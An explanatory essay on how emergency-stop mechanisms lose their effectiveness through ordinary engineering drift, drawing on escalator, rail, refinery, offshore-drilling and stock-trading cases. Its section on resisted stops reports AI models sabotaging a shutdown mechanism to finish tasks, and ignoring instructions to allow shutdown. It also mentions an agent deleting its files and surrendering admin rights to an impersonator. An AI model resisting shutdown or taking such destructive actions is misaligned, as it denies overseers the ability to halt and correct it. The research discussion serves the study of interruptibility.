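# Why systems built to be interruptible lose that property through ordinary engineering drift

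## What makes a running system stoppable, and what engineering drift is

Interruptibility is the ability of people to halt a running system completely and in time, leaving it in a state that does no further harm. Engineers have built it into machine tools, trains, refineries and trading software, and they now try to build it into AI agents, which are AI models that a program runs in a loop with access to tools such as files, email or a command line. In its guidance on emergency stop devices, the European Commission counts both the control that a person operates and the components that then halt the dangerous functions as part of the device. The stop path is everything a stop must pass through to take effect, from the person or sensor that triggers it to the brake or software that carries it out. Any part of that path can change after the design is finished, usually because someone wants more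 speed, lower cost or better reliability. Engineering drift is the gradual change of a system through such decisions, each of which makes sense locally and is made without any intention of weakening safety.

The red button at the foot of an escalator is about the simplest stop path. Anyone may press it, the danger is in plain view, and the steps halt at once. It can still fail. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous machines, describes a death at Davis station near Boston. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator. The steps caught him and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes with a marked stop button beside them, until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later. In July the same escalator trapped a second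 rider, after the transit authority had run a campaign reminding people to use the buttons, and this time it was stopped within about two minutes. The machinery did not cause the first delay, though one comparison cannot prove that the campaign shortened the second.

### Seven conditions

The button takes a good deal for granted. A bystander has to recognise the danger and feel entitled to act. There is only one escalator, nothing is waiting in a queue, and a motionless staircase is a reasonable place to leave people standing. Few other systems are so obliging. Spelled out for the general case, a stop works when:

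1. someone notices the trouble, or a sensor does, and may act on it;
2. the command reaches the system;
3. it takes effect in time to prevent most of the harm;
4. it covers every copy of the system and all in-flight work, meaning actions already started or queued;
5. the system ends in a safe state, one in which people can leave it without causing new harm;
6. it stays stopped until someone deliberately restarts it;
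7. the stop path survives the fault it is meant for.

A stop can meet most of these requirements and still fail one. In 2013, a motor fault filled a carriage with smoke at Holland Park on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Perez points out that the alarm had worked as designed. On current trains it applies the brakes only at a platform; between stations it sends a message to the driver, who decides where to halt. The passengers could not tell whether anyone had received their message.

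As a system grows, its stop mechanism can easily fail to cover all of it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard on emergency stops, uses "span of control" for the section of machinery that a particular stop device governs, which designers fix in advance. But an operator can start another copy of a software system in seconds, and nothing guarantees that the old stop reaches it. A stop can also miss work already in progress. Perez notes that a halted AI agent leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent, and a clean stop has to close each of them.

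A stopped system can also start moving again. On the evening of July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold the train alone, so it also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to supply them with air. That night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed, and the air pressure began to leak away. Just before one in the morning, the train started to roll. The derailment and the fire that followed killed forty-seven people. The train had stood still for hours without being in a safe state. For ordinary machines, ISO addresses a milder form of this problem by requiring that a stop hold until a person resets it by hand, and that the reset not itself start the machine.

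The last condition, surviving the fault, usually requires some independence. European Union machinery rules require self-propelled machines to have, where safety demands it, an emergency device with fully separate controls in case the main brake or its energy supply fails. Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically if an expected validation signal does not arrive within a set time, so losing the connection also stops the machine. Independence is harder to preserve when the protective device runs on software. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state, and according to Perez it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

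### Ways of stopping a machine, and a plant that has no off switch

An emergency stop is a safety function that a person triggers with a single action. A stop category describes how the machine then comes to rest. People often confuse the two, and Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* tries to clear this up. The electrical standard for machinery, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* explains. Category 0 cuts power to the moving parts immediately. Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, and then cuts it. Category 2 is a controlled stop with the power left on.

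Whether it is safer to cut the power or leave it on depends on the machine. A heavy spinning blade may coast for some time after the power is cut, whereas a motor that still has power can brake it. A robot arm may need power to hold up a weight, but an arm with power can also move again if its controller malfunctions. According to a manual from the motor maker JVL, the standard allows only category 0 or category 1 for an emergency stop, and the choice between them depends on a risk assessment.

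ISO adds a demanding requirement: designers must arrange the emergency stop so that a person deciding whether to press it need not consider what will happen next. For a chemical plant that is out of reach. A refinery or a reactor holds material under pressure, at high temperature or partway through a reaction, and the running process keeps those forces in check. Switch it off abruptly and the result may be a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas, which is what the stop was supposed to prevent. (ISO exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.)

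Trained operators shut a plant down in a fixed order, following written procedures. An automatic shutdown system of sensors, logic and valves backs them up, and relief valves and physical containment back up that system. Designers commonly set up the automatic system so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards its safe state. Perez notes that American law also provides for orderly shutdown: even when a court halts a workplace operation because of imminent danger, it must allow the operator to shut down "in a safe and orderly manner". A plant therefore has a much longer stop path than an escalator, with many more parts that can fail unnoticed.

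### Who may stop it, and on what evidence

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it reduces stopping to a device. For any stop, Perez asks what is technically possible, who has the authority, what evidence triggers it, and whose knowledge counts. The answers become steadily less reassuring from escalators to AI agents.

| Question | Escalator | Chemical plant | AI agent |
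|---|---|---|---|
| What is technically possible? | An immediate halt, generally safe | A staged shutdown; an abrupt one is dangerous | Partial halts at several sites; stopping one may leave the rest running |
| Who has authority? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each over a part |
| What evidence triggers a stop? | A hazard anyone can see | Thresholds set in advance | Largely the firm's own judgement |
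| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | That of certified experts and officials | Developer, deployer and user each know a part |

Authority matters because the person who sees a hazard is often not entitled to shut anything down. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. Authority can also be too loose. Perez reports that an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

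Perez concludes that stopping is fundamentally a legal and institutional problem rather than an engineering one. Davis station supports that conclusion, but Lac-Mégantic and Triton fit it less well, because the problems there were whether a halt would last and whether the protective device could still work. Three of his questions concern people, and the other has to cover everything technical. The seven conditions above mostly break down that one question. His questions also describe a stop only at a given time, and a stop that passes when installed may fail five years later.

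### What delay costs

A simple model helps to show how a stop can weaken while nobody touches it. Suppose a system does harm at a steady rate. Then

harm = rate of harmful action × (time to notice + time to decide + time to reach the system + time to drain in-flight work)

In an invented example, a cleanup program starts deleting the wrong customer records at a rate of five per second. Its operators need 120 seconds to notice and 30 to decide to stop it. The stop command takes 10 seconds to reach the program, and deletions already in the queue continue for another 20. In total, the deletions last 180 seconds and 900 records are lost.

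A stop command that arrived instantly would save 50 of the 900 records, but halving the time to notice would save 300. A hundred records disappear after the program receives the order to stop, so an operator watching might reasonably conclude that the stop had failed.

If someone then doubles the program's speed, for good reasons, the same stop still works perfectly but takes effect only after 1,800 deletions. To keep the loss at 900, the whole response would have to fit into 90 seconds, which is less time than the operators need just to notice the problem.

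The model is crude because it assumes that every action does equal harm and that queued work drains at full speed. If the queue tapered off evenly, the system would delete about 50 records in the last 20 seconds instead of 100. With a good backup the deletions might do almost no harm, while a single bad action elsewhere might be beyond repair. If the command never arrives, the time to reach the system has no upper limit. But the model includes the period before anyone knows there is a problem. A diagram of the emergency stop in ISO (1996), an earlier edition of the standard, starts its timeline when a person becomes aware that a stop is necessary, and by then two thirds of the damage in the deletion example has already happened.

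This happened on railways. When a Metropolitan Railway train broke down on the line in 1898, its rear guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and fix detonators to the rail, small charges that went off under the wheels of the next train and signalled its driver to stop. The 1933 rule book that Perez consulted in a London archive still gave the same distances. But trains were getting faster and needed more room to stop, so the guard had to walk further, and eventually the method became impractical even though the detonators worked as well as ever. In this case the railways noticed the problem and moved to radio, lineside telephones and a wire clip that makes the signalling system register the track as occupied.

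### Why people let a stop decay

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives a model of why organisations sometimes miss this drift. Jens Rasmussen, whose research grew out of work on industrial plants at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, pictured a workplace as a space of possible ways to do the job, bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Managers press for efficiency, which moves work away from the economic boundary, and workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from the workload boundary. Both pressures tend to push work towards the limit of safety. Everyday variation in how people do things, which he compared to the random motion of gas molecules, keeps producing new ways to get closer to that limit. A safety campaign can counter these pressures, but only while people keep it going.

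Extra layers of protection make this movement harder to see. Rasmussen observes that when a system has several defences, breaching one "has no immediate, visible effect". How much margin one department has left depends on how much the others have used, which it usually cannot find out. His example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The people in charge of the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, berths and timetable had each made decisions that suited their own work, and together those decisions made the accident possible. He expected such defences to degenerate systematically wherever pressure on costs dominates.

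Rasmussen's argument applies especially strongly to stop paths, although he does not single them out. Nobody uses the stop in normal operation, so a broken one causes no trouble until somebody needs it. A proof test, which makes the device perform its function to reveal hidden failures, takes staff time and may interrupt production, so both of Rasmussen's pressures discourage it.

Competent people can feel comfortable throughout this drift, and pressure alone does not explain why. The sociologist Diane Vaughan took up that question in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol had found damage to the seals of the booster rockets on flights well before the 1986 disaster. They analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and what they had accepted once became part of the standard for judging the next flight.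 Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and it happened while the people involved were largely following their own procedures. Something similar may have happened at DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas, where a gas release killed four workers in 2014. High-pressure alarms sounded, but the staff attributed them to a familiar, long-standing problem with condensate in the pipes.

Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) sees Rasmussen's influence in the writings of several safety researchers, including Sidney Dekker. Dekker's 2011 book *Drift into Failure* explains drift through a combination of scarcity and small steps. One of its main cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000 after a screw mechanism in the tail wore out. In the years before the crash, the airline had extended the interval for lubricating that part from a few hundred flight hours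 to roughly 2,500. Each extension was modest compared with the one before it, and the regulator accepted the schedule. Dekker argues that the organisations meant to protect safety can take part in the drift, because they too judge each step against the last one.

A serious objection to all of this is that anyone who already knows how a story ends can pick out, from thousands of ordinary changes, the few that led to the ending and call them drift. Plenty of organisations make similar changes without having an accident, and nobody writes books about them. Rasmussen says that working people practically never follow rules to the letter, so after an accident it is easy to find someone who broke one. He meant this as a warning against blaming individuals, but it also weakens accounts of drift, because if small departures are everywhere, finding some before a disaster proves little. His model gives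 no way to measure how far a given workplace is from the boundary, so it does not answer the objection. Dekker is well aware of the problem, having written a good deal against hindsight in accident investigation.

The objection is easier to answer for stop paths than for "safety culture" in general, because a stop has a definite job and investigators can check whether it did that job. A claim of drift is well supported when records from the time show that the stop once worked, that something later changed, and how the change disabled the stop or left it unable to keep up. The claim is stronger still if a test the day before the accident would have exposed the fault. If investigators have only a series of unfortunate decisions, calling them drift adds little.

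### Lost, missing and resisted stops

That standard also separates drift from the absence of a stop, which can look the same from outside. Drift affects a stop that once worked, like the guard's detonators, but some systems never had one. Perez imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account and no physical switch to press. The designers of that system left the stop out. In his coding of recorded AI incidents, the technical means to stop were mostly missing for physical and agentic systems. Regular testing can catch a stop that is decaying, but a system built without one needs to have it installed.

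Some systems work against being stopped. Perez cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen AI models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs for certain models. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown did not reliably prevent the sabotage. Those situations were contrived, and in a benchmark of realistic, harmless tasks, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%. Perez finds that an agent in a realistic setting more often crosses a line through a series of steps that each look reasonable. This is drift in the agent's behaviour during a task, whereas engineering drift consists of changes people make to the system around the agent.

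Much of the research on "interruptible" AI concerns agents that resist being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how to keep a learning agent from treating interruptions as part of its task, since an agent that loses reward whenever someone presses the stop button may learn to avoid or disable it. Their proofs concern what the agent learns from its rewards and assume that the button works, so they don't cover a stop path that has decayed.

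The two problems overlap in the agent program, the conventional software around the model that carries out its requests and holds its permissions. For example, the model can only produce a request to send an email, and the program sends it. Perez concludes that people can stop the agent there, whatever the model produces, by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, provided that the agent cannot alter those controls.

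## Buncefield 2005 and Deepwater Horizon 2010: shutdown devices that had stopped working unnoticed

A shutdown device that breaks while idle has a hidden failure, which shows only when somebody tests or needs the device. Two of the best-documented cases come from the oil industry. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a switch meant to stop a tank from overfilling no longer responded to the rising fuel. On the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in 2010, wiring and battery faults had damaged both halves of a duplicated emergency system on the seabed. In both cases, people had been testing the equipment regularly.

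### A tank that kept filling

Buncefield, in Hemel Hempstead, was the fifth-largest fuel distribution site in the United Kingdom. The independent inquiry into the explosion there ended in 2008 with the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *The Buncefield Incident*, but pending prosecutions kept much about the underlying causes out of print. The missing part followed in 2011 in the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*. (The Competent Authority is the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency, acting jointly as the regulator of such sites.)

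At 18:50 on Saturday, December 10, 2005, a pipeline from a refinery in Essex was delivering unleaded petrol into Tank 912, which could hold six million litres. A gauge measured the level and displayed it in the control room. At 03:05 on Sunday the reading stopped changing, although petrol was still flowing in. The gauge also drove three alarms set at increasing heights, and because the frozen reading was below all of them, none sounded. An independent high-level switch, set above all three, should have sounded a final alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it did neither. At 05:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof.

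A white vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across in the still air. Tanker drivers waiting to load and people outside the depot noticed it and told the staff. Somebody pressed the fire alarm at 06:01. The alarm also started the firewater pump, and a spark from that pump probably ignited the cloud. By then more than 250,000 litres had escaped.

CMS's *Buncefield Investigation Board publishes Final Report* reports that the blast and fire injured 43 people. The fire spread to more than twenty tanks and lasted five days, and fuel and firefighting foam seeped into the chalk aquifer under the site. Nobody died, but the industrial estate next door would have been much busier on a working day. The Construction Index's *Buncefield safety failings identified* (2011) puts the economic cost at £894 million. A court fined five companies a total of about £4.35 million, including £1,000 each for the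 manufacturer and the installer of the switch.

After the gauge froze, the staff could have prevented the spill by stopping the flow at any time in the next two hours and 32 minutes. As in the deletion example earlier, most of the delay passed before anyone noticed the problem. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, but nobody told the supervisors. Each minute of delay then added 15,000 litres instead of about 9,200.

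### A switch that its own test could disable

The gauge had stuck 14 times since August 31, when the tank came back into service after maintenance. Supervisors sometimes freed it by "stowing" it, which meant raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. Other times they called in the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, whose engineers got it moving but never found out why it stuck. Nobody recorded these failures in the site's defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened. The quick fix probably did as much harm as the fault, because it led staff to treat the gauge's failures as routine.

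The high-level switch was newer. Investigators recovered it after the fire, and SHP, a health and safety magazine, reported early evidence that whether it could work had depended on the position of a test lever. In normal use, the tank's floating lid would rise with the fuel and lift a weight hanging from the switch. The weight would raise a magnet, which would trip the alarm and shutdown circuit. The lever let a technician raise the magnet by hand to test the circuit without overfilling the tank.

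The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had designed the switch so that customers could also use it to detect a low level. Technicians tested a low-level switch by pushing its lever down. On a high-level switch, a lowered lever served no purpose and kept the magnet from rising, so the lever had to be padlocked in the horizontal position.

In an earlier version of the switch, the test handle was a small plate that sat in a notch and would have been hard to dislodge by accident, so it did not need the padlock to stay in place. In 1996 TAV replaced the plate with a larger lever that was easier to reach and took fewer parts to make. Without the notch, only the padlock kept the lever from dropping, yet the instructions still described the padlock as a security feature. Motherwell fitted the new switch on July 1, 2004, and left the padlock off, apparently because its staff thought the padlock was there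 to prevent tampering. After the periodic tests, they left the lever either down or free to fall.

A test the day before the accident would not necessarily have exposed the fault. A technician who raised the lever moved the magnet directly, so the alarm would sound whatever position the lever had been in before. The switch would have passed the test, and it might have stopped working again as soon as the technician let go. Only someone who checked where the lever came to rest, and knew why that mattered, would have found the problem.

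The record otherwise supports a claim of drift quite well. TAV simplified a part, and the depot replaced an old switch with what everyone took to be an equivalent one. The site's safety report called for a formal review before critical equipment was replaced, but nobody carried one out. Staff had also grown used to running the depot without this protection. By early April 2004 they knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, and they kept the tank in use for almost three months until the new switch arrived. Tank 911, a busy petrol tank, had operated without a high-level switch for at least nine months.

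The Competent Authority noticed that the depot depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often inoperative. Rasmussen had described this kind of dependence between departments, and here it arose between two instruments on one tank. One supervisor saw part of the danger and asked for a backup high-level switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable.

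### A stop button connected to nothing

The control-room screen showed a red "stop" button beside the picture of each tank. Pressing it should have closed all the valves at the side of the tank, but nobody had ever fitted the equipment to make it work. Some supervisors did not know this, and Motherwell had never tested the button. Unlike a device that has decayed, the button had never worked, but a supervisor in an emergency would have seen no difference. A working button might have taken several minutes to close the valves, which would have been fast enough at any time before about half past five.

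Three pipelines fed the depot. The supervisors controlled one of them, the Finaline from Humberside, and had an emergency button for it. Staff elsewhere controlled the other two, including the one filling Tank 912. Until the mid-1990s, when the companies on the site separated their operations, a single team had overseen both the tanks and the supply from those two lines. After the separation, the supervisors could not see whether either line was running or how fast. Apart from the high-level switch, the only ways to stop one in an emergency were to telephone another terminal or activate a call point on the neighbouring company's site. The supervisors also understood that slowing these two lines could bring a financial penalty, so they gave them priority over the Finaline.

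The depot's throughput had quadrupled since the late 1960s, and much of the increase came after the Shell terminal next door closed in 2002. Storage space ran short, and supervisors sometimes let the fuel rise past the "high" alarm and occasionally past the "high-high" one. The eight supervisors each had their own way of using the alarms, and some also relied on a small alarm clock they had brought into the control room. They had come to routinely control the filling with alarms meant to catch mistakes. On the night of the accident, the supervisors appear to have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. The display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack with four others on the only screen.

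Cost cutting explains only part of this. The judge who sentenced the companies said that the prosecution had not made it a major part of its case, and spoke instead of "slackness, inefficiency" and complacency. Supervisors worked twelve-hour shifts, sometimes 84 hours in a week, but they also resisted hiring another colleague because they would have lost overtime pay. Rasmussen's two pressures cover much of this, but neither explains why the installers misunderstood the padlock.

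### The deadman on the seabed

The Deepwater Horizon was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico for BP. On April 20, 2010, the crew was temporarily sealing the well so that it could be used for production later. The cement at the bottom had failed, and oil and gas rose to the rig and exploded, killing eleven people. The blowout preventer, a 57-foot stack of valves and rams on top of the wellhead, should have contained the oil and gas. Its last resort was the blind shear ram, a pair of steel blades that close from opposite sides, cut through the drillpipe and seal the well.

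The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Blowout Preventer System* (2012) lists several ways to activate this ram. The crew could close it from a control panel or press an emergency disconnect button, which would also release the rig from the well. An "autoshear" would close it if the upper part of the preventer broke away from the lower part, and a remotely operated underwater vehicle could trigger it on the seabed. The system that has received the most attention is the automatic one, known as the deadman, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) reconstructs in detail. Once the crew had armed it, it should have fired when three things were true together:

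1. electrical power and communication from the rig had failed;
2. the preventer's two control units had lost contact with each other;
3. hydraulic pressure from the rig had gone.

An explosion severe enough to cut the cables and the hydraulic line would produce all three conditions. So losing the connection was the trigger, as it is for remote-controlled machines. But the deadman still had a lot to do after losing the rig's power, and for that it needed charged batteries and stored hydraulic pressure.

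The two control units, called the blue pod and the yellow pod, were duplicates. Each contained two computers, each with its own 9-volt battery. Each computer energised one of two wire coils around a valve, and either coil could open the valve and send fluid to the ram. A shared 27-volt battery in each pod powered the coils. Any one of the four computers should have been able to complete the sequence alone.

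In the blue pod, testers found wires that were broken, missing, disconnected or in the wrong place. The Board believes that, once the crew armed the deadman, this wiring falsely indicated that power and communication from the rig had failed. The pod then ran on its 27-volt battery while it monitored the hydraulic pressure, and the battery was flat before the day of the accident.

In the yellow pod, someone had wired the crucial valve so that its two coils produced opposing magnetic fields. The second coil was a backup, and either could open the valve by itself. But when both received current, as they should in an emergency, their fields cancelled out and the valve would stay shut. According to the Board, the valve opened anyway because one of the pod's 9-volt batteries was probably too weak to work in the cold near the seabed, so only one coil received a command.

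### What the ram did, and when

At about 21:43 that evening, the crew closed a rubber seal around the drillpipe, but the seal leaked. At about 21:47 they closed a sturdier one lower down, which held, but oil and gas already above it kept rising. The first explosions came at about 21:49. A few minutes later a crew member pressed the emergency disconnect button on the bridge, but there was no sign that it had worked.

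The Chemical Safety Board concluded that the explosions had most likely triggered the deadman and that the yellow pod had moved the blades. But the drillpipe had bent away from the centre. Closing the lower seal had left the pressure inside the pipe far higher than outside it. No pipe is perfectly straight, and on a slight curve the inside pressure has more wall to push against on the outer side, so a large enough difference can make the pipe buckle. The blades caught only part of the bent pipe and punctured it. If the Board is right, the automatic stop reopened a well that the crew had sealed minutes earlier.

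Other investigators have read the evidence differently. The ram may instead have closed on April 22, when an underwater vehicle triggered the autoshear. Video from that day supports an activation then, though the Board points out that this does not rule out an earlier one. Det Norske Veritas (DNV), which examined the recovered preventer for the US authorities, thought that the autoshear, or possibly the deadman, had closed the ram. Bud's Offshore Energy's *More on the Deepwater Horizon BOP failure* (2011) quotes DNV and asks why it had excluded the emergency disconnect, which had worked when testers operated it ashore. Transocean, which owned the rig, argued that the blue pod's battery had gone flat only after the pod had successfully fired.

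The disagreement over the yellow pod stems partly from a testing error. DNV's first tests of the pod's valve gave inconsistent results, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Government releases DNV's findings on Deepwater Horizon BOP*. Later work showed that the test equipment energised both coils when its operators thought they were using one, and vice versa. The corrected results show that the valve always opened with one coil energised and, with one exception, stayed shut with both. The complete yellow pod closed the ram in all three laboratory trials, but the first closure was delayed, which the Board attributes to a battery dying during the trial. The Board reproduced that behaviour with a similar valve.

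This explanation fits the test results well, but it relies on inferring a battery's state in April 2010 from its behavior months later. The Board did not claim certainty, and it could not rule out every other explanation for the bent pipe, partly because BP and Cameron, the preventer's manufacturer, did not supply performance data it had requested. The wiring faults existed regardless of these uncertainties. No one established when or how they arose, but neither could have passed Cameron's factory tests, so presumably someone introduced them after the equipment left the factory. This partly supports the case for drift, because the system once worked and later changed, but no one has identified the decision that changed it.

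### How the tests missed it

The crew tested the parts of the preventer every week, including the blind shear ram. For these tests they could use a low-pressure command suited to closing the blades on an empty hole. The deadman used a high-pressure command, which passed through a different valve, the one with the opposing coils. The weekly tests showed that the blades could move, but they did not test the high-pressure route that the deadman would use in an emergency. Regulations did not require anyone to test that valve's function before or after the preventer went into the sea.

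The Board found no record that anyone had tested the valve itself. Internal emails suggest that Transocean's staff had rebuilt it on the rig. Transocean and Cameron both had written instructions for testing rebuilt valves by energising the two coils together, which would have exposed the error immediately. Testing each coil separately would not have revealed it.

Even a full rehearsal of the deadman could have missed the trouble. Any one of the four computers could close the ram, so a crew that cut the power and hydraulic supply would see the test succeed even if only one computer worked. Redundancy makes a stop more likely to work, but it also makes the loss of one part harder to notice. Cameron's factory procedure avoided this problem by testing each computer separately. It also had technicians remove power before hydraulic pressure in one test and reverse the order in the next. The blue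 pod's wiring faults would have made the deadman fire too early in one of those tests. After the disaster, the American Petroleum Institute added a deadman test to its standard, but when the Board reported in 2014, the standard still did not require crews to test each computer separately.

Crews almost never test the cutting itself, because shearing pipe can damage the blades. Here too, the system had changed in a way that made it harder to stop. Engineers who studied blowout preventers for the US regulator reported in 2004 that stronger and heavier drillpipe was making it harder for a given ram to cut and seal. In earlier tests described by the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, five of seven preventers cut and sealed in the workshop, but only three of six did after allowing for the pressure at working depth.

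On the Deepwater Horizon, the crew drilled most of the Macondo well with 6⅝-inch pipe. The preventer's 2001 manual listed its blind shear ram as able to cut pipe of this size, and the ram had done so once in 2003, but by the method Cameron published in 2007, the pipe exceeded the ram's capacity. Transocean's workaround was to cut the pipe with a stronger ram and then seal the well with the blind shear ram, but the deadman could not carry out that sequence. As with the railway guard's detonators, the demands on an unchanged device had grown. By the night of the accident, the crew had changed to 5½-inch pipe, which was within the published limit.

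### The arithmetic of hidden failures

Engineers can estimate how often a device of this kind will be dead when somebody needs it. Suppose that it fails dangerously, without any outward sign, at a constant rate of λ per year. A test every T years finds any such failure, and technicians repair it at once. At a time t after the last test, the probability that the device is dead is 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt while that number is small. The probability starts at zero, climbs to about λT just before the next test and then returns to zero. Its average is about half the peak:

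average unavailability ≈ λT / 2

The table uses λ = 0.02, or about one failure in fifty years of service. It gives results for a single device and for a pair in which either device can do the job, assuming that the two fail independently and that technicians test both at the same time.

| | One device dead | Both devices dead |
|---|---|---|
| Tested every year (average) | 1.0% | 0.013% |
| Untested for ten years (average) | 9.4% | 1.2% |
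| Untested, at the end of the tenth year | 18% | 3.3% |

The short formula gives 10% for ten untested years, but the exact figure is lower because the curve flattens as λt grows. Safety engineers sort protective functions into integrity levels, and the Chemical Safety Board notes that level 2 implies fewer than one failure in a hundred demands. With a yearly test, the single device is at that limit. By the end of ten untested years, it falls short even of level 1, which allows one failure in ten, although no one has changed anything on it.

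Going from one year to ten without a test makes a single device about nine times as likely to have failed, but makes it about ninety times as likely that both devices in a pair have failed. So an organisation that adds a backup and then tests less often because of it may lose much of the added protection. The devices in real pairs also rarely fail independently. The two pods on the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer came from the same manufacturer, and both had wiring faults.

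A partial test finds faults only in the components it covers. If a yearly test covers components that account for 70% of the failure rate and the other 30% go untested for ten years, the average unavailability is about 3.6%, compared with 1% if the yearly test covered everything. Testing the same components every day would still leave 2.9%, all from the untested ones. At BP's Texas City refinery, which exploded nine months before Buncefield, technicians tested a high-level alarm by pushing its float up with a metal rod. The alarm sounded, but the method hid a defect in the float, and the alarm failed on the day of the explosion, when liquid should have raised the float. Raising the lever at Buncefield also didn't test whether rising liquid would trigger the device. The depot's procedure called for a yearly test of the full shutdown, but from only one tank. Software stops can have the same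 gap in testing, as Cloudflare's engineers discovered in 2025 when they used a kill switch on a type of rule it had never been tried on.

The formula also assumes that testing does no damage. If one test in twenty leaves a switch disabled, and the next test cannot detect this, the switch will be disabled about 5% of the time however often people test it. For a device like the one on Tank 912, errors made during testing could matter more than all its component failures.

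### What IEC 61511 asks for

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, requires operators to proof-test the whole system, from sensors to valves, following a written procedure. They may test different parts at different times, but must test each often enough to deliver the reliability that the safety function needs. They must also record how they found the equipment and how they left it, and at Buncefield the record of how it was left would have been the more useful of the two.

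A bypass deliberately disables a safety function, usually so that technicians can test or repair it while the plant keeps running. The standard permits bypasses, but the plant has to restrict who can apply one, for instance with a key or a password, make sure the operators know about it, limit how long it lasts and keep a log. Production may continue only if an analysis shows that other measures make up for the lost protection, and someone must verify afterwards that the bypass has been removed.

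In the spring of 2004, the depot ran Tank 912 with a switch that staff knew did not work. This was effectively a bypass, and there is no sign that the depot put any substitute protection in place. The standard had been available since 2003, but nothing suggests that the operator had compared its practice with it. After the fire, the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) first covered the systematic assessment of integrity levels, then high-integrity protection against spills. HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on* credits a joint group of regulators and industry with setting new benchmarks for overfill prevention and automatic shutdown in 2009.

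Rules about bypasses work only if people recognise a bypass when they create one. Leaving the lever down had the effect of a bypass, but the technicians who did so believed they had just finished a successful test. A written procedure could have told them to return the lever to the horizontal and lock it, but only if whoever wrote it understood what the padlock was for. TAV's remedy was to add a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal, whether or not anyone understands the padlock.

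## Stock trading without pre-trade checks: how the race for speed weakened the stop

Nobody at Buncefield meant to disable the high-level switch, but in American stock trading in the 2000s, some brokers knowingly left out the checks that could have stopped a bad order, because each check slowed their clients slightly relative to competitors. American regulators banned the practice in 2010, and the European Union later required trading firms to have a kill switch, a control for disabling something quickly. Then in 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion.

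### How an order reaches the exchange

Only brokers can be members of an American stock exchange, so everyone else has to trade through a broker. A trader's program sends an order to the broker's computers, which pass it to the exchange under the broker's market participant identifier, a code that shows who is responsible for the order. The exchange's matching engine then pairs the order with an opposite one. After that the trade generally stands, although exchanges sometimes cancel obvious errors.

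A broker's computers are a natural place to block a bad order. Software there can check each order against price and size limits, add up the client's orders, and reject an order before it reaches the market. The broker has good reason to do this because it is legally responsible for all trading under its identifier.

Some clients wanted a shorter route, so they used "sponsored access", sending orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier. Some of these arrangements still had a filter on the way, and those without one became known as "unfiltered" or "naked" access. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to ban the practice in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), saying that a broker offering naked access might not know what its clients were trading and might be unable to control it. Some brokers took their clients'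 word that they had controls of their own. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, compared this in *Statement at SEC Open Meeting* (2010) to lending your car to a friend without a licence and letting him drive alone.

The consultancy Aite Group estimated that naked access made up 9% of American stock trading in 2005 and 38% in 2009, according to a Reuters report quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *“Naked Access” now 38% of U.S. Trading* (2009). The SEC used the 38% figure but also asked the public what the true share was, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

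This drift occurred across a whole market. The SEC noted that some brokers had refused to offer naked access because of the risk, and feared that competition would force them to offer it anyway. The economic pressure Rasmussen described contributed to the drift, but the loss of protection was much easier to see than at Buncefield because everyone involved knew that the check was gone.

### When a stop becomes a report

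A broker can also check orders after they have gone out, but a check at that point can only report a bad order, not stop it. A pre-trade check holds each order until it passes, so a bad order that fails does no harm, however long people take to notice it. With a later check, someone has to decide what to do and then stop the program, which keeps trading in the meantime.

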